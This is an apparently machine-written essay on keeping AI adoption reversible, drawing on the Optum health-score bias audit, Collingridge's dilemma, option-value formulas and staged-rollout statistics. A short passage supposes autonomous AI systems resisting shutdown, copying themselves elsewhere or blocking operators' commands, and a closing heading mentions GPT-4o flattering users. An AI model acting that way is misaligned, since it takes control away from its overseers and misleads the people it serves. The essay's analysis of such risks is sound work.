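# Deployment practices that keep the adoption of AI reversible

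## Errors that surface late, and what it means to reverse a deployment

An organisation can reverse its decision to use an AI system if it can still change the system, replace it or stop using it without more expense or disruption than it can bear. This tends to get harder over time, as staff who once did the task by hand leave or forget how, old procedures lapse, and other software comes to rely on the system's output. Many faults show up in the first weeks, when going back is easy, but some take years to appear, and by then a hospital or a benefits office may no longer know how to do the work any other way. Organisations, suppliers and regulators have a handful of practices for keeping such late faults correctable, but they have to adopt them before anyone knows what the fault will be.

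This section is about value errors, which are gaps between what developers have built or trained an AI system to pursue and what the people it serves would want on reflection. A system with a value error can run for years exactly as its designers specified, because the mistake is in the specification. Some value errors show up quickly, such as when a delivery-routing program ignores speed limits and brings in fines within days. A slow-surfacing error is a value error that normal testing and early use do not reveal, because its harm comes late or is spread thinly across many people. The detection lag is the time between putting a system into use and having good enough evidence of an error to act on.

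### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software covers roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, audited one of the largest of these products. The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

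The software predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs), excluding race. The hospital in the audit treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who looked at further data and considered enrolling them.

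This was reasonable to build because sick people generally cost more to treat, claims data record costs well, and hospitals ran the programmes partly to save money. But spending measures the care a person received, and Black patients in the United States receive less care for the same illness. Some of the reasons are related to poverty, such as poor transport or jobs and children that leave no time for appointments. Others are directly related to race, including discrimination by doctors and a long-standing distrust of medicine.

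Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its outputs and the objective its makers had given it. They took all the primary care patients whom a large academic hospital had enrolled in risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015, and compared the 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 White patients. Their test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for some outcome Y if

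E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. The whole case turns on what one puts in for Y.

The equation very nearly holds when Y is cost. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An inspector checking the product against its specification would have passed it. But the equation fails when Y is illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a program that predicts cost accurately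 will rank them too low on need.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This commonly quoted result depends on measuring need by a simple count of conditions. When the auditors trained new predictors on the same hospital's data, the shift was smaller but still large. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a predictor of cost and 26.7% under a predictor of chronic conditions.

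Statisticians call this label bias. The label is the quantity that developers train a program to predict. The case has become the standard illustration. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in full for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) discusses it as a well-known example.

This was still an error, though one could object that hospitals wanted to find expensive patients and the software found them. Obermeyer and colleagues grant part of this objection, but reply that the product's stated goal was to find complex health needs, and that care management does not lower costs overall. It works by preventing sudden deteriorations, and it raises spending on things like primary care and help at home. A hospital that thought this through would not want to give places to the patients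 who had been easiest to spend money on. The definition of a value error includes the words "on reflection" to cover cases like this.

### Why it took so long, and what followed

The audit covers scores from 2013 onwards and appeared in October 2019, so the error took at least nearly six years to detect at this hospital. The delay is odd, because the diagnoses and laboratory results that exposed the error came from the hospital's own records, and researchers had known for two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with equal needs.

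Part of the explanation is that no single person was in a position to see the health score's error. A doctor sees patients one at a time and cannot judge from them whether a score is right across a population, a point that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes about a different product. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. This was an ordinary performance fault that anyone could have found by comparing the alerts with the diagnoses. The same kind of check would have found no fault in the health score, because its predictions matched the outcomes it was designed to predict.

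In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including the one in the audit, and judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The reviewers had the same target in mind as the developers, which seems a fairer explanation of how the flawed tool came into general use than US Senator Wyden's (2024) later statement to a hearing that "there was nobody watching".

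Obermeyer and colleagues took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. On one measure, Black patients in that national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data, inputs and training process the same and changed only the label, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers wrote of rolling out such improvements in a later round of development, but had not yet done so at the time of publication.

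New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it, in a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, and Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement quoted in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Optum said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise".

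The audit had already tested that defence and found that doctors were correcting very little of the error. After doctors' review, 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

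### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, its users could change it easily, but they know too little to see the need. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a passage that *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes and examines. His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but none of them could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol.

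In the modern version of the argument, *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that errors surface late because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process entrenches the technology, as other technologies and habits grow up around it and make it harder to abandon.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was a lost cause, so he argued that decision makers should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe what this involves in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A society should keep several technical options alive and favour many small units over a few huge ones, even if it gives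 up some economies of scale. Where nobody can tell in advance what a remedy would cost, it should favour options with low fixed costs, so that it wastes less money if the choice proves wrong. It should also keep monitoring technologies after the decision, including those that everyone has come to take for granted.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy builds an objection on this. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Developers who are advised to pay for correctability therefore cannot know how much to spend, and the mistakes that eventually turn up may be too small or too rare to justify the expense. Collingridge answered that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system alone, without predicting what will happen to it. That may be so, but a buyer still would not know whether the flexibility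 is worth its price. Croy holds that the effects of most technologies can be partly foreseen, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

The health score supports Croy's argument. Unlike a motorist in 1908, a buyer in 2013 who had read the research on race and health spending could have predicted this error, and one comparison would have confirmed it. Rough estimates of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do are often available, and they can be used to estimate option value, the value today of being able to change a decision later. The fix was also technically simple, since it needed only a different label, but the industry had settled on cost, and that stood in the way.

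### Three kinds of reversal, and repair

If a hospital had read the audit the week it appeared and wanted to act, "switching off" the system could have meant several things, with different results.

A rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version of the same system, was probably the quickest way to reverse the deployment. It would have helped only if an earlier version predicted something other than cost, and the cost target looks like part of the basic design. The relabelled score that removed most of the bias was a new version, so a hospital could not get it by rolling back. Rollback is useful when an update introduces the fault. For example, the relabelled score might have reached hospitals and turned out to rank patients with a single very severe illness too low, as an index that counts conditions might. A hospital could then have restored the old version within days, even if no rival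 sold anything better and its staff had no other way to sort patients.

Supplier replacement moves the task from one provider's system to another's. In this case, a hospital could have signed a new contract, transferred its data successfully and still kept the error, because the whole industry predicted cost. New York's regulators seem to have anticipated this, since their demand covered Impact Pro "or any other data analytics program" with the same fault. But if one competitor had been selling a tool that predicted chronic illness, replacement would have fixed the error, which rollback could not do, and the hospital would not have had to manage without a tool.

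Withdrawal means no longer using AI for the task and doing it another way. If every supplier's system and every past version had cost as its target, only withdrawal would have removed that target. The hospital would then have had to rank tens of thousands of patients some other way, perhaps by counting the active conditions in their records or by asking doctors for nominations. Whether doctors would have chosen better is uncertain. They made only small corrections in the audit, which is not encouraging, but this is weak evidence about their unaided judgement because the score had already determined which patients came to their attention. A hospital can withdraw a system completely and find that the old method has its own bias, or that nobody has time to carry it out.

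None of the three can repair harm already done. Changing a hospital's software in 2019 doesn't make up for the extra care a patient with diabetes missed in 2014. To repair that harm, the hospital has to work out whom the score passed over, find them, and offer care or compensation. This requires its old scores and records, which a hasty withdrawal might destroy. The hospital could also repair harm without any of the three, for example by inviting the patients it had missed into the programme this month while leaving the faulty score running for everyone else.

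### What reversal presupposes

All of this assumes that someone can technically turn the system off. Software does not stop a hospital from cancelling its risk score, though contracts, staffing and habit might. More autonomous systems might resist being turned off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment, which may involve strategic behaviour by the system and inadequate containment, from gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over authority until they cannot realistically take it back. They argue that delegation alone does not lead to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

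Practices for reversibility act on the institutions around an AI system. If the system could copy itself elsewhere or block its operators' commands, an expiry date in a contract would help very little, and engineers would first have to make sure, by technical means, that they could shut it down.

Five practices help to keep the switch usable where it does work. In a staged rollout, an organisation releases a system to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a set date unless someone renews it. A non-AI fallback is a staffed and practised way of delivering the service without the system. Data portability, the ability to take records, settings and histories out of one system and use them in another, makes it practical to replace a supplier. Limits on institutional dependence keep an organisation able to perform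 a function acceptably without a given system.

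## What the ability to reverse is worth

Every practice that keeps a deployment reversible takes money or staff time, or slows work down. To decide how much to spend on these practices, an organisation has to estimate what it would gain from being able to change its mind. Economists worked out how to make this estimate in the 1970s while studying decisions about wild land.

### An idea from environmental economics

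Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. It knows fairly well what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, since nobody has screened most of its species for medicines. Analysts usually replaced the unknown value with an average and picked the option with the larger total. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method is biased towards clearing. A government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but it cannot undo the clearing. If it will know more by next year, keeping the forest has an extra value that the averages miss, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year as "the irreversibility effect".

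The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses invented numbers to work through a choice between keeping and clearing a forest. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and clearing it in the second period is worth 140. If it doesn't, clearing it in the second period is still worth 140, but keeping it is worth only 60. Someone who waits can take the 320 in the first case and the 140 in the second, while someone who has to commit today will be wrong in one of the two cases whichever option they choose.

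Business investment has the same structure, as Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, explain for general readers. A firm can build a factory today at a cost it will never recover, or it can wait a year and see whether the price of its product goes up or down. If it builds now, it gives up the chance to see the price first, and it should count that loss as part of the cost of the factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the forest and factory models side by side and showed that they are formally equivalent. In both,

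option value = E[value of the best choice] − value of the choice that is best on average,

where E is the expected value over everything the decision maker might learn. This is never negative, because a person who learns the facts can always ignore them and do what they would have done anyway. It is zero if they learn nothing before the second decision.

An irreversible action can still be right. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", and that one should then weigh the benefits against the costs as usual.

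The forest's owner has an option to start later, whereas an organisation that has adopted an AI system may have an option to stop. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (1996), the option to expand generally makes a firm less keen to invest now, and the option to disinvest makes it keener. For example, a hospital has a reason to wait if it can buy a risk score next year, but it also has a reason to try the score now if it can get rid of it next year.

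### A two-period formula

The value of the option to stop is easy to quantify. The model below adapts one from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). In the original, a single planner always acts on evidence of harm and can withdraw the system at no cost. Real institutions may not act on such evidence, and withdrawal has a cost, so the adapted version adds a probability of acting and an exit cost.

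An organisation adopts an AI system fully for two periods, each of them perhaps several years long. The system yields a benefit b in each period. With probability µ it also has a value error, which does damage d in each period, and d is larger than b. The organisation multiplies anything that happens in the second period by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1. If it can never stop using the system, the expected value of adopting is

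(1 + δ)(b − µd).

Now suppose that it can reconsider after the first period. The system is harmful with probability µ. The organisation recognises the harm in time with probability q, and having recognised it, removes the system with probability r. Removal has an exit cost of k. In the second period the organisation then gets −k, where it would otherwise have got b − d, so it is better off by d − b − k. Multiplying this gain by the chance of all three events, and discounting it, gives

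option value = δµqr(d − b − k).

Once k reaches d − b, the option is worth nothing, because leaving costs at least as much as staying. An organisation in that position would keep running a system it knew to be harmful, and by its own accounting that would be the right decision.

For example, take b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.2. A harmful system then does four times as much damage as good, and one system in five is harmful.

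| Situation | Option value | Total value of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| No way to reverse | 0 | 0.38 |
| Certain detection and action, free exit (q = r = 1, k = 0) | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| The same, with an exit cost of one period's benefit (k = 1) | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Certain action and free exit, but q = 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.434 |
| Certain detection and action, but k = 3 or more | 0 | 0.38 |

Fisher's general expression gives the same 0.54. Someone who must decide about the second period in advance expects 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 from continuing. Someone who will know by then whether the system is harmless continues only if it is, which happens in 80% of cases, and so expects 0.8. The difference is 0.6, or 0.54 after discounting.

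With these numbers, perfect reversibility more than doubles the value of adopting the system, and an organisation should be willing to give up as much as half a period's benefit for it. But the factors multiply, so improving one achieves little if another is close to zero. Suppose a hospital builds a fallback that cuts its exit cost from 1 to 0. The fallback is worth 0.18 if the hospital is sure to notice harm, but only 0.018 if it has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. Broadly, staged rollouts raise q, sunset clauses raise r, and non-AI fallbacks, portable data and limits on dependence lower k.

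A low q also means that an uneventful first period says very little about whether the system is safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is harmful, given that nobody has found any harm, is

µ(1 − q) / (1 − µq).

With q = 0.1, this is 0.18/0.98, so the probability falls only from 0.20 to about 0.18. Hospitals that used the biased health score for years without complaint learned almost nothing about it.

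### What the formula leaves out

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. The model also omits several things that matter in practice, starting with false alarms. If an organisation wrongly removes a harmless system with probability f, it loses δ(1 − µ)f(b + k). With f = 0.1 and a free exit, the loss is 0.072, more than the 0.054 it gains by catching one harmful system in ten. Acting on a check that flags good systems as often as bad ones is therefore worse than having no check.

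The formula also treats the exit cost, k, as fixed, but k tends to grow with time. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. Early heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But submarine programmes picked the light-water design, private companies followed, and the alternatives fell behind until switching was very expensive. Governments had more success with leaded petrol and with freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, because they could push industry towards substitutes that worked, at a higher price. A longer first period would therefore raise both q, because there is more time to notice harm, and k. The two-period model cannot show how these effects balance.

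The formula also has no term for repairing the damage of the first period. It simply sums benefits and damage, so a loss that ruins a few people counts the same as small losses to many people that add up to the same total. This simplification matters for the theory too, because the early results assumed either all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise in a straight line. When neither assumption holds, the prospect of learning does not always favour the flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that this effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

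The few estimates of how large option values are in practice all come from environmental decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, in which the option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what respondents would pay. Results this far apart suggest that an organisation should estimate the option value for its own case, even if it has to guess some of the inputs.

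### Does the chance to learn favour going slower or faster?

Economists who apply this reasoning disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, mostly because they assume different things about where evidence of harm comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal the following year, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which would be a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after everyone can see that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many sectors have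 switched.

Gradual adoption is then best, starting where the potential damage is lowest. In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up. If no disaster occurs, the probability is still 13% after ten years and takes about 40 years to fall to 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption partly because they assume damage increases with capability, and partly because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

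Gans assumes that the chance of spotting a harmful system equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner who waits learns nothing about a system that nobody uses. In the published version of the paper, Gans (2025) concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, and that the case is stronger when adoption is potentially reversible.

The numbers from the earlier example show how much reversibility matters here. A planner who ignored learning would adopt as long as b exceeds µd, which means up to µ = 0.25. If the planner can withdraw freely and full use is certain to reveal any harm, the first period is worth b − µd, and the second is worth b with probability 1 − µ and nothing otherwise. The total, b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b, is positive as long as

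µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39.

When µ is between 0.25 and 0.39, the first period makes a loss on average, but it still pays to try the system, because the planner keeps it only if it proves harmless. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, which would put the limit at 0.61.)

If the planner cannot withdraw, they have to choose what share x of the economy to expose in the first period. The expected value is

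(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The second term is the value of learning. It is zero when x = 0, because nothing is in use to reveal the harm, and it is zero when x = 1, because there is nobody left to spare. Full adoption is best only up to

µ = b / ((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1/6.7 ≈ 0.15.

Above this value, partial adoption is better than full adoption. At µ = 0.2, the best share to adopt is about 69%, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption. Some adoption remains worthwhile up to about µ = 0.29, so even a planner who expects a loss and cannot undo the decision may want to expose part of the economy to learn from it.

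Both models support the view that an institution can adopt AI sooner if it keeps the decision easy to reverse, but they differ on what to do when reversal is impossible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for switching a sector, the expected loss from a disaster is multiplied by the probability that the sector cannot switch back. If that probability were zero, their reason for going slowly would disappear. They also grant that early adoption may help people learn, though it may also raise the risks.

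Environmental economists had the same dispute forty years ago. A. Myrick Freeman objected to Arrow and Fisher that sometimes the only way to learn what development will do is to develop. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought such cases were less common. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the California coast, but a biologist can study whether a forest plant has medical uses without cutting down the forest. They added that even when development is the only source of evidence, it matters how much development is needed, whereas Freeman had assumed that any amount would be enough.

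If a very small pilot could reveal everything, it would be worth δ(1 − µ)b, or 0.72 in the running example. Full adoption is worth 0.92 if exit is free, so the pilot would be too cautious. If exit is impossible, full adoption is worth only 0.38 and the pilot is much better. The two options are worth the same when the exit cost k is (b − µd)/δµ, or about 1.1, which is slightly more than one period's benefit. A planner with these numbers should adopt fully only if exit would cost less than that.

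### A speed limit for technology that cannot shrink

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can learn both from scaling up and from letting time pass. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only once the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

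They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm may scale up in each period. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were running the technology itself with its current information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

They prove in their first theorem that no other scheme of taxes and limits gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly how skewed its incentives are. Setting the cap this way secures at least what the regulator could achieve alone. The firm's private knowledge can only improve on that, because if the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, it must have found a reason for caution, and a reason that persuades a risk-loving firm is good enough for everyone else.

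The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Of the schemes that offer this best guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never do better by replacing it with a new scheme. This is useful in practice because firms tend not to take a rule seriously if they expect the government to abandon it.

Both theorems assume that scale never falls. A firm in this model can stop expanding but can't shrink, so rollback, supplier replacement and withdrawal are all impossible. The speed limit is best seen as a policy for technologies that society cannot remove. If an organisation has kept its exit cost low, a cap designed for irreversible technology would probably be too strict.

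Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. This is reasonable evidence about errors that show up quickly, but much weaker evidence about errors that surface slowly, for the same reason that years of uneventful use were weak evidence about the health score.

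### Errors that more use does not reveal

Gans's case for speed depends on heavier use bringing earlier evidence, which it does for many faults. If a delivery-routing program ignores speed limits, a company with a thousand vans will find out sooner than a company with ten.

When errors are slow to surface, wider adoption does little or nothing to reveal them sooner. If an AI tutor left children unable to work through a hard problem on their own, and this became obvious only when they reached university, enrolling twice as many ten-year-olds would double the number of children affected without revealing the problem any earlier.

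Other harm is spread thinly over many people. Wider use does at least produce more data on this kind of harm, but the health score shows that a lack of data may not be the problem. One hospital's records were enough to expose the score's bias once someone compared the scores with illness instead of cost, and another 100 million users would not have prompted anyone to make that comparison.

Suppose that exit is free and action certain, but q stays at 0.1 however widely people use the system. Under the formula, full adoption is then worthwhile up to µ ≈ 0.26, compared with 0.25 for a planner who ignores learning and 0.39 for one who is sure to notice harm. This removes almost all of the argument for adopting faster in Gans's result. Wider use still has its ordinary benefits, but it also means more damage if the system is harmful, and probably a higher exit cost.

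Gans has a good reply to people who would rather test systems in a laboratory until they are sure. Laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but not those that emerge as people change their behaviour around it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once everyone uses it. This is a strong argument for some real use, but it does not show that more use is better. For errors that need time to develop, we will usually learn more from a modest deployment that runs for years than from a huge one that runs for months.

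A low q weakens the case for delay just as much. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence comes with time whether or not anyone uses the system. Under that assumption, the planner who cannot reverse does better by waiting one period than by adopting at once only if the wait has at least a 37% chance of exposing a harmful system. With a 10% chance, waiting is worth 0.23 and adopting at once is worth 0.38. A pause mostly postpones the benefits if nobody is looking for the right problems.

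### The cost of waiting

Advocates of caution usually give too little weight to the objection that caution forgoes benefits. In the running example, delaying by one period loses 0.2 on average. If the system is harmless, as it is four times out of five, the delay loses the full benefit of 1.

Current practice may also be harmful. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where governments that wait for better science avoid wasting money on unnecessary controls, but warming continues while they wait, and that may be irreversible too. In medicine or public administration, the method that an AI system would replace may be slow or biased. So b should measure the improvement over the existing method, which can be large. If b is 2 instead of 1 and everything else is unchanged, waiting loses 1.2 on average, while even perfect evidence would be worth only 0.36. The planner should then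 adopt at once, even if adoption cannot be reversed.

Gans argues that the benefits of AI are better established than its harms, and cites several studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Gans also warns that the mere prospect of regulation can discourage innovation, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of legal liability.

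The evidence of productivity gains is real, but we would expect to see the same evidence if the new system were also causing errors that surface slowly. Benefits such as faster work appear in the first months, while the harm from such errors appears later. An early comparison will favour the new system whether or not it is harmful in the long run, so an organisation should not treat a lack of early evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

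The objection also applies mainly to delay. Of the five practices, only staged rollouts necessarily postpone benefits. An organisation can adopt a system fully on the first day and still keep its data portable, set an expiry date and train staff to work without it. It can compare the costs of these practices with the option value they add. Suppose that an organisation has no workable alternative to its system, so that k = 3, and that a fallback costing 0.1 over the two periods would reduce k to zero. If the organisation is certain to act on what it finds, the fallback adds 0.54q. It pays for itself only if q, the chance of recognising harm in time, is above about 19%. A firm that bears only part of the damage would need a higher chance, because it gains less from stopping.

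## Staged rollouts and what they can detect

A staged rollout mainly raises q, the chance of recognising a harmful system in time. Because it starts with a small group, it also limits how many people the system can harm before anyone notices. The formula omits this second benefit because it treats the damage in the first period as fixed.

### From the first users to everyone

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that drafts decisions on claims. The agency can start in what engineers call shadow mode, running the system on real claims and storing the drafts where no caseworker sees them. tianpan.co's *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code*, a blog post for software teams, recommends shadow mode because a team can see where the old and new outputs differ before the change reaches any user. But the agency can't learn this way how caseworkers will behave once they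 see the drafts, so it next needs some real first users.

Volunteers are the easiest choice, but they tend to like new tools and may forgive faults that others would report. If the agency picks the first offices at random, it can compare them with the rest and attribute any large difference to the system. It may also want to wait until a later stage to include claims where a mistake could make someone lose their home.

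The agency then decides what to measure. Speed and caseworker satisfaction are easy to record, but they are probably what the supplier worked hardest to improve. A value error is more likely to show up in the number of appeals that claimants win or the number of people who give up claiming, which take longer to count.

The agency should write down the rule for enlarging the group before the results come in, or a team eager to launch will find a reason to call them good. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for AI agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory. The team freezes the new version and tests it on cases that nobody used to develop it. To pass, the version must beat the current one by a set margin on at least one main objective. It must not fall more than a set margin below a fixed reference version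 on any protected ability, and it must pass every mandatory check, such as limits on data access, however well it scores elsewhere. A small share of users then tries it before everyone gets it. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it on a working agent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is a similar rule in which a regulator sets the cap.

The agency also needs to set the level of harm at which it will return to the earlier version. A sudden jump in rejected claims could trigger an automatic rollback, but when the signs are less clear, a named person needs the authority to decide. The earlier version must still be available and able to read the records the new one has written.

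### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the first n claimants come through without a single case of some serious harm. If the true rate of that harm is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean cases, the true rate may still be one in 1,000. If ten million people then start using the system, it could harm 10,000 of them.

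This calculation assumes that people recognise each case of harm when they see it. Often the harm is a small shift in something that varies anyway, such as test scores or mood, and then the agency needs a comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of Δ standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

people. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,600 people per group. A shift of 0.01 needs roughly 160,000, since dividing the effect by ten multiplies the sample by a hundred.

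A shift of 0.01 standard deviations makes no noticeable difference to most people. But suppose the measure is a depression score with a bell-shaped distribution, and that anyone more than two standard deviations above the average needs treatment. The shift then moves about 0.05% of people over that threshold. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Among that many users, about 270,000 more would need treatment.

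A hold-back group is a group of people whom an organisation keeps off a system for comparison. If nearly everyone else uses the system, the organisation knows their average almost exactly, so the hold-back group needs only about 80,000 people rather than 160,000.

A staged rollout can't detect harm that appears after observation ends, however large the sample, so q can't be higher than the chance that the detection lag is shorter than the observation period. If the lag is equally likely to be anything up to ten years, six weeks of observation limits q to about 1%. In the running example with free exit, the option to stop would then be worth about 0.006, compared with 0.54 if detection were certain.

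### Harm that comparisons of individuals miss

Comparing people who have a system with people who don't assumes that one person's use does not affect anybody else. Suppose job applicants begin to write their letters with an AI assistant. Those who use it get more interviews than those who don't, so the assistant looks beneficial in a test that compares individuals. But as polished letters become common, employers stop reading them and judge applicants by their university instead. This hurts applicants with and without the assistant equally, so the comparison doesn't show it.

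To put this in symbols, let Z be 1 for an applicant who uses the assistant and 0 for one who doesn't, and let s be the share of all applicants who use it. If

outcome = α + τZ + γs,

then comparing users with non-users in the same job market gives τ, because s is the same for both. Going from no use to full use changes the average outcome by τ + γ. With τ = 1 and γ = −2, the test finds a gain of 1 while the rollout causes a loss of 1. A bigger sample would only measure τ more precisely.

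Comparing cases handled with and without the system also misses changes that affect the whole institution. If a benefits agency cuts its appeals team because the system's drafts look good, claimants whose cases the system never handled will wait longer too, so the comparison won't show the delay.

Hold-back regions partly solve this problem. If the agency introduces the system throughout some regions and keeps it out of others, the difference between them includes the spillovers. But people in one region share an economy and a set of managers, so data on a million of them is much less informative than data on a million unrelated people. Suppose 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between regions. With ten regions that have the system and ten that don't, the agency cannot reliably detect a shift smaller than 2.8 × √(2 × 0.01/10), or about 0.13 standard deviations, however many people live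 there. Records from before the introduction can make the comparison more precise. The comparison still misses effects that cross regional borders, as it would if employers all over the country stopped reading letters.

Few agencies would keep a region off a useful system forever, but a stepped introduction only requires some offices to wait. Offices join in random order on fixed dates, and each serves as a comparison until it joins. If twelve offices join six months apart, the first will have used the system for three years while five are still working without it, so the comparison may reveal a harm that takes three years to appear. The agency has to separate the effects of the system from those of a recession or a new law, which is difficult because use of the system rises steadily over the same years. The comparison ends when the last office joins, after five and a half years. Until then,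 the waiting offices keep doing the work by the old method, which also makes the system easier to abandon.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

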